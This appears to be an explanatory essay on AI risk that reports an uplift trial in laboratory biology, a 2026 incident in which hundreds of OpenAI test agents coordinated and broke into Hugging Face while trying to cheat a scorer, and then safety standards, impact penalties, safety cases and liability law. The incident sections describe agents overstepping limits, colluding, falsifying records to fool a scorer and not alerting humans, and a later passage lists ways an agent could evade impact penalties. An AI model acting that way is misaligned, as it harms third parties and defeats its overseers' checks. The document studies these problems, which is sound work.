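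The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with language models achieved (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, but it also provides no evidence that AI helped.

Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In the group with language models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with language models also got further through the procedures on most tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

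So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Leading models had already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so the trial is good evidence that such scores overstate what an untrained person can do with a model's help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. An AI system that needed laboratory work done would do better recruiting trained biologists than instructing beginners. The trial doesn't measure how much a model could achieve with skilled helpers or a robotic laboratory.

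### The attack on Hugging Face

In each of these studies, people chose the task and the model attempted it. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence about propensity, which is how likely a system is to use a capability in a given way when free to do so.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack one program in a specified way, and the instructions ruled out other methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was not a permitted target. Two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from another research group later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened.

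According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method because of a flaw in the test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the discussion was about ways to cheat. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private data. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, so a tendency in that model could appear in hundreds of agents at once.

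The harm to others was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to this test or a similar one. It found no effect on other customers' models or software. The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

### What were the agents trying to do?

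OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. That is fair as a description of what OpenAI intended, since it didn't want anyone to attack Hugging Face, but it is misleading about the agents, which planned the break-in, divided up the work and kept going once they were inside. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to look at the marking scheme intends to break in, even if he wishes the teacher no harm.

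An AI system intended an action, in this sense, if it chose the action because of a result it expected and would probably have chosen differently if it had expected another. Investigators can look for evidence of this in what the agents wrote and did.

Early accounts, including those from Hugging Face's investigators and The Decoder, suggested that the attack was an attempt to steal the answers. METR read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning and judged instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

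The agents' behaviour supports METR's view. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden method, a check OpenAI had not set up. They therefore hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to make a dishonest answer look honest.

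METR also had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
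| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The two motives are hard to tell apart, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. Both searches would have looked much the same to Hugging Face.

This evidence has weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives its behaviour. METR didn't have time to check the classifications, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says the report discloses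 any removal that was important to its conclusions.

If the agents wanted only answers, keeping answers off the internet would remove the temptation, but if they wanted a passing mark, they would have reason to interfere with anything that might affect it, including the scorer and the record of their own actions. METR found that agents did try to falsify those records. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they only rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

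### Knowing that it was wrong

Agents attacked Hugging Face even though they often wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether attacking it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. When an agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for data, a second agent rejected the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent ended its reasoning with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

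These agents therefore understood what people wanted and did something else, as in the tax adviser example. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

The case gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample had an interest in gaining access and credentials, which would help with many goals besides passing this test. But some agents accepted experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or end their runs early, so that others could learn from the result. These agents evidently did not put self-preservation above everything else, though many of them had little time left or believed they had already failed.

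METR saw no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. The agents broke in to achieve another goal, and they gave the company's interests too little weight to hold back.

### Was it a human mistake?

A rival explanation is that the main cause was how people ran the test. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI had also disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

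The marking scheme may have made matters worse. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, and that cheating escapes notice with probability p. Admitting defeat is worth 0 and cheating is worth p, so an agent that cares only about its mark should cheat if it has any chance of getting away with it. If being caught cost an extra penalty c, cheating would be worthwhile only if

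p > c ÷ (1 + c).

The agent would need a better than 50 percent chance of escaping notice with a penalty of 1, and a better than 90 percent chance with a penalty of 9. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one cause of the behaviour. It can't explain all of the behaviour, because agents that sacrificed their own tasks for others were not simply maximising their own marks.

California's attorney general gives the human explanation in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an unsafe environment and ignoring warning signs, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests more strictly and increased monitoring, and that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its commercial services.

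Better isolation would have prevented this attack, but weak isolation only explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, not why they used that access. An agent that stopped when it recognised that something was outside its task would have done no damage in the same environment, and at least one agent did refuse.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

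People are also responsible for the disposition, because they trained the models. In an experiment that Financiarul describes, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to obtain the correct answers. The experiment shows how developers could create such a tendency by accident, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's research model acquired its behaviour this way, and METR's investigation did not cover its training.

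Even if human error was the main cause, that would not weaken the claim that a system's behaviour matters regardless of intent. OpenAI did not want the attack, and it happened partly because of oversights that well-meaning people could make again. But human error would be evidence against the idea that no one could have contained the system.

### Other incidents, and how common they are

Besides the Hugging Face incident, California's complaint cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a library of shared software, according to IBTimes UK. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped test environments to cheat, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

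Stricter isolation has not ended the problem. IBTimes UK reports that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another of its agents allegedly left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, the company detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

The number of incidents is hard to interpret. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had reported only 27 cases publicly. These were not 80 successful attacks, and nobody has published how many comparable runs went as intended. Companies may also have missed some incidents.

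Even for the Hugging Face attack, the share of agents that joined depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 3.5 percent joined, but many of the 20,000 never had the opportunity. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, but these agents had already looked for ways to cheat.

Neither figure predicts how often an ordinary customer's AI will attack somebody. In this test, models were asked to break into software, many were given impossible tasks, and some safeguards were off. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But impossible tasks also come up in ordinary work. A manager may ask for a saving that can't be made or a report on data that doesn't exist.

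The agents were also far from superintelligent. They spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. A more capable system might have realised that it could simply submit its dishonest answers, and Hugging Face would then have suffered no attack. So the same disposition can do less visible harm in a more capable system, at least while that system has an easier way to cheat.

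The limited damage also does not show how far the agents would have gone. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents' control probably shut them down, but it could not find out what. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

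## What standard of safety does such power call for?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did limited damage, so OpenAI could study what went wrong and tighten its controls. Nobody could learn in this way from a failure that destroyed civilisation. The more damage a system could do, the more confident people need to be that it will behave well before they give it the chance to do that damage.

Suppose people will tolerate an expected loss of 1 unit a year from a system, where a unit might be one death or a million pounds of damage. The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss that a failure would cause, so

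highest tolerable chance of failure = 1 ÷ loss.

Testers could try to show that a system meets this standard by running it many times. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent after about 3 ÷ p trials, so testers who see no failures in that many trials can be 95 percent confident that the true chance of failure is below p.

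| Loss if the system fails | Highest tolerable chance of failure per year | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

Each trial has to represent a year of operation, because the tolerable chance is per year. A thousand copies running in separate situations would need 3,000 years to complete three million trials. If the system failed once, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

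### What testing cannot show

Aircraft engineers already work to standards like these. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and aim to keep catastrophic ones below one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

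They rely on indirect evidence instead. As *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains, careful development gives engineers confidence that faults are rare, and they infer from this that failures will be rare too. Let f be the chance that a program has no dangerous fault, and p the yearly chance that a faulty program fails. Then

chance of n years without failure = f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^n.

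The probability of avoiding the loss never falls below f, however long the program runs. If a system could cause a loss of 1,000,000 units once and would run for 50 years, an f of 99.995 percent would be enough, because it would keep the expected loss over that time to at most 50 units.

So much confidence is hard to justify in a system that learned its behaviour from data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) concludes that nobody can guarantee in practice that such a system will never fail, because its surroundings are too uncertain. The realistic aim is a statistical guarantee, which gives high confidence that the error rate is below some small number. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which is about self-driving cars, warns that operational testing alone cannot establish extremely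 low failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also cites an American military standard which says that past data cannot establish how likely a software function is to fail.

The trials also have to resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that each situation must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation. If three million trials consisted of 30,000 different situations, each repeated a hundred times with trivial changes, they might rule out only failure rates above 0.01 percent. The expected loss could then be 100 units a year.

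The most important situation for a superintelligence is one in which it really could change the world drastically, and nobody can safely test in advance how it would behave then. A system that could tell a test from reality might also behave well only during the test.

People can give the system less power, make it limit its own effects, or find better evidence about its behaviour than trials provide.

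### Giving the system less power

Reducing the possible loss from 1,000,000 to 1,000 cuts the number of trials from about three million to about three thousand. The simplest way to reduce the possible loss is to restrict what the system can affect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guards for agents built on language models. Progent grants each use of a tool only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that tidies a mailbox under such guards might be able to move messages but not delete them. The guards work from outside the model, so they don't depend on its good behaviour.

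Developers can also limit how hard a system pursues its objective. Marklund and colleagues mention two common methods: keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, and stopping the training early. They prove that a flawed objective can be useful in a limited system, but their theorem shows only that a suitable limit exists, not how to find it. The same limits also reduce how much good the system can do, so a developer with competitors will be tempted to relax them.

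### Penalising large effects

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed giving an AI a reason to change the world as little as possible, so that its designers would not have to specify everything people value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a version of this called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before acting, the agent compares how well it could achieve each of these goals after the action with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. It then subtracts a penalty for the difference:

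adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|] ÷ [sum of Qᵢ(nothing)].

R(a) is the reward for action a on the agent's real task. Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the dam system has three auxiliary goals: growing wheat in the valley, running barges and storing water. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each.

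| Action | Task reward | Wheat | Barges | Water | Total change ÷ 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the turbines harder | 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.07 |
| Flood the valley | 1 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 0.53 |

Without a penalty, the system floods the valley. If λ is 1, running the turbines harder is worth 0.53 and flooding is worth 0.47, so the system does not flood the valley, even though no goal mentions the villagers. It floods the valley if λ is below about 0.86 and does nothing if λ is above 9.

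The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power or avoiding shutdown. In one of five small simulated worlds, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch. An agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, but an agent penalised only for losing abilities disabled it, because staying on did not reduce its abilities. The full method passed all five tests, but it had a perfect model of each world. A version that learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test, because most of the effect of disabling the switch came later.

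The method has also worked, less consistently, in a game with billions of possible states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, compared a penalised agent with an ordinary one. In one task, the penalised agent earned 111 percent of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. In another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

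*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews several weaknesses of impact penalties. One is the difficulty of choosing what to compare the world with. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If it compares the world with how things would have gone had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. In one test, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoids this problem, but a self-driving car that does nothing in a bend will crash.

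Designers also have to decide which changes matter. A powerful system might calculate that its work had put the Earth slightly off balance, and that this would significantly alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be a trivial change in comparison if changes were measured by the mass displaced. To rule this out, designers need to build in some human values. They may not need a full account of what is good, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is justified usually agree that it is a large event.

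A capable agent could also evade the penalty. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself can do, so the agent might build a second system without those restrictions, or persuade a person to act for it. It might distort its model of the world so that large effects looked small. The penalty also depends on the agent's predictions, so it would not have saved the villagers from a landslide the dam system failed to foresee.

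Much of what people want from a superintelligence, such as a cure for cancer, would have a large effect. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* suggests deliberate loopholes that permit a particular large benefit, but designers would then have to be sure that the loophole let through only that benefit. Setting λ is hard for a similar reason. Designers could start with a very strong penalty and weaken it until the system became useful, but the system might become dangerous at the same point, and some of the harm might appear only years later.

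### Assuring the behaviour

People who want a system to have large effects need good reason to believe that those effects will be safe. In other industries, developers often set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a simple example from machine learning. A program that recognises stop signs on German streets has to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images before its developers can claim, with a stated level of confidence, that it meets their target. The images must be a representative sample of the streets where the program will run.

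A developer of a powerful AI system might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that other safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would not cause one even if it could. Each claim needs different evidence. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes evaluations of whether a model has capabilities that could cause extreme harm from evaluations of its propensity to use them harmfully.

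A single success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. Similarly, a single harmful act reveals a problem with how a model tends to behave, but a long record of good behaviour does not establish what it would do in new circumstances. Developers can more easily support the claim that a system *can't* cause a catastrophe while systems are weak. As systems become stronger, developers have to rely more on the claim that they *won't*, which is harder to support.

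### Rules that ignore motive

Some rules already depend on what a system can do, whatever its makers intend. OpenAI's safety framework sets capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards, even without evidence that anyone plans an attack. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed the model as OpenAI's first at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities.

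Anthropic's thresholds also leave room for judgement. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies can rewrite their own rules. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

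The European Union's AI Act (2024) is harder for companies to change. It classes general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" if they have high-impact capabilities. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training compute is a crude measure, since a more efficient method could produce an equally capable model with less of it, but regulators can also classify models on other grounds. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) said that governance initiatives barely addressed systems that act autonomously. The Act partly addresses this, because its criteria for systemic risk include a model's autonomy and its access to tools.

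Courts can apply a similar principle after harm has occurred. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. American law makes an exception for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which few people carry out and which remain very risky even when everyone is careful. Someone who causes harm through such an activity must pay for it however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems the same way.

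Strict liability of this kind gives developers a reason to look for precautions that regulators have not thought of. But no company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and no court would be left to enforce payment after human extinction. Weil therefore proposes extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of a much larger disaster, even if nobody was malicious or reckless. Suppose an AI causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster. The uncollectable part of the expected harm is about $1 billion, so the developer would have to pay about that much on top of the $10 million. But a court would have to estimate the probability without having seen any such disaster, and a tenfold error would change the extra damages tenfold.

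### Is capability the right trigger?

Capability is a poor guide to harm on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the simple idea that a more capable AI is more dangerous, because the danger also depends on autonomy, access, the ability to keep operating, and the surrounding safeguards. A rough formula shows how misleading capability can be:

expected loss = chance of access × chance of harmful use × possible loss.

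A system that could cause a loss of 1,000,000 has an expected loss of 0.1 if it has a 1 percent chance of obtaining the access it would need and a 0.001 percent chance of causing the harm once it has that access. A weaker system that could cause a loss of only 1,000 has an expected loss of 10 if it already has access and has a 1 percent chance of misusing it. A regulator who looked only at capability would focus on the first system, even though its expected loss is lower.

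However, access and propensity are less stable. A customer can give a system access in an afternoon, and the stronger system's expected loss would then rise to 10. If its developers had also misjudged its propensity and the true chance of harmful use was 1 percent, the expected loss would be 10,000. The same two mistakes could never raise the weaker system's expected loss above 1,000. Capability is therefore a good reason to inspect a system more closely, because it limits how much harm a mistake about access or propensity can cause. It would be a bad reason to ban a system whose access and behaviour had already passed that inspection.

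### Can extreme stakes justify anything?

The rule at the start of this section seems to permit almost any precaution if the stakes are high enough. If someone claims that a system could cause a loss of a trillion units, the rule requires its chance of failure to be below one in a trillion. No evidence could establish a chance that low, so the claim alone would be enough to stop the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The downsides of precautions are equally uncertain, and a restriction may increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue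 that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

These are good reasons not to derive policy from a guess multiplied by an enormous number. One safeguard is to count the losses a precaution causes as well as those it prevents. If a precaution reduces the yearly chance of losing 1,000,000 units of value from two in a million to one in a million, it is worth 1 unit a year. People should reject it if it would delay medicines worth 5 units a year. But for someone who values humanity's survival at a billion units, the same precaution would be worth 1,000 units a year. They can justify precautions that cause far greater losses, but they still need evidence that a precaution reduces the risk at all.

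Uncertainty also counts against the developer. If nobody can calculate the chance that a superintelligence will fail, nobody can show that it is below 0.0001 percent. To show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. But nobody would have pushed the asteroid closer while astronomers were still measuring it. It is reasonable to ask a company for evidence of safety before it gives a system great power, just as people ask an aircraft manufacturer for it before passengers board. A government that wants to stop others from building AI at all needs a much stronger justification.

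### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding shocks than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost is falling, so a ban would require increasingly harsh enforcement. If most applications relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Restrictions could also deprive defenders of tools that attackers would build anyway.

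They would put the main defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the email is for advertising or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the email. They expect such defences to help against misaligned AI too. They also recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and competition between AI developers.

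Most of these measures are useful on any view of the risk, and they make the required standard easier to meet. If better defences cut the possible loss from 1,000,000 to 10,000, the tolerable chance of failure rises to 0.01 percent and the number of trials falls to about 30,000. Resilience is also compatible with a developer's duty to test its own system and limit what that system can access. This duty is separate from the question of who else may build one.

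The conflict is sharpest over policies such as releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautious support for now and readiness to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course works for a subsidy or a reporting rule, which a government can withdraw, but it would come too late for a released model, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies of it.
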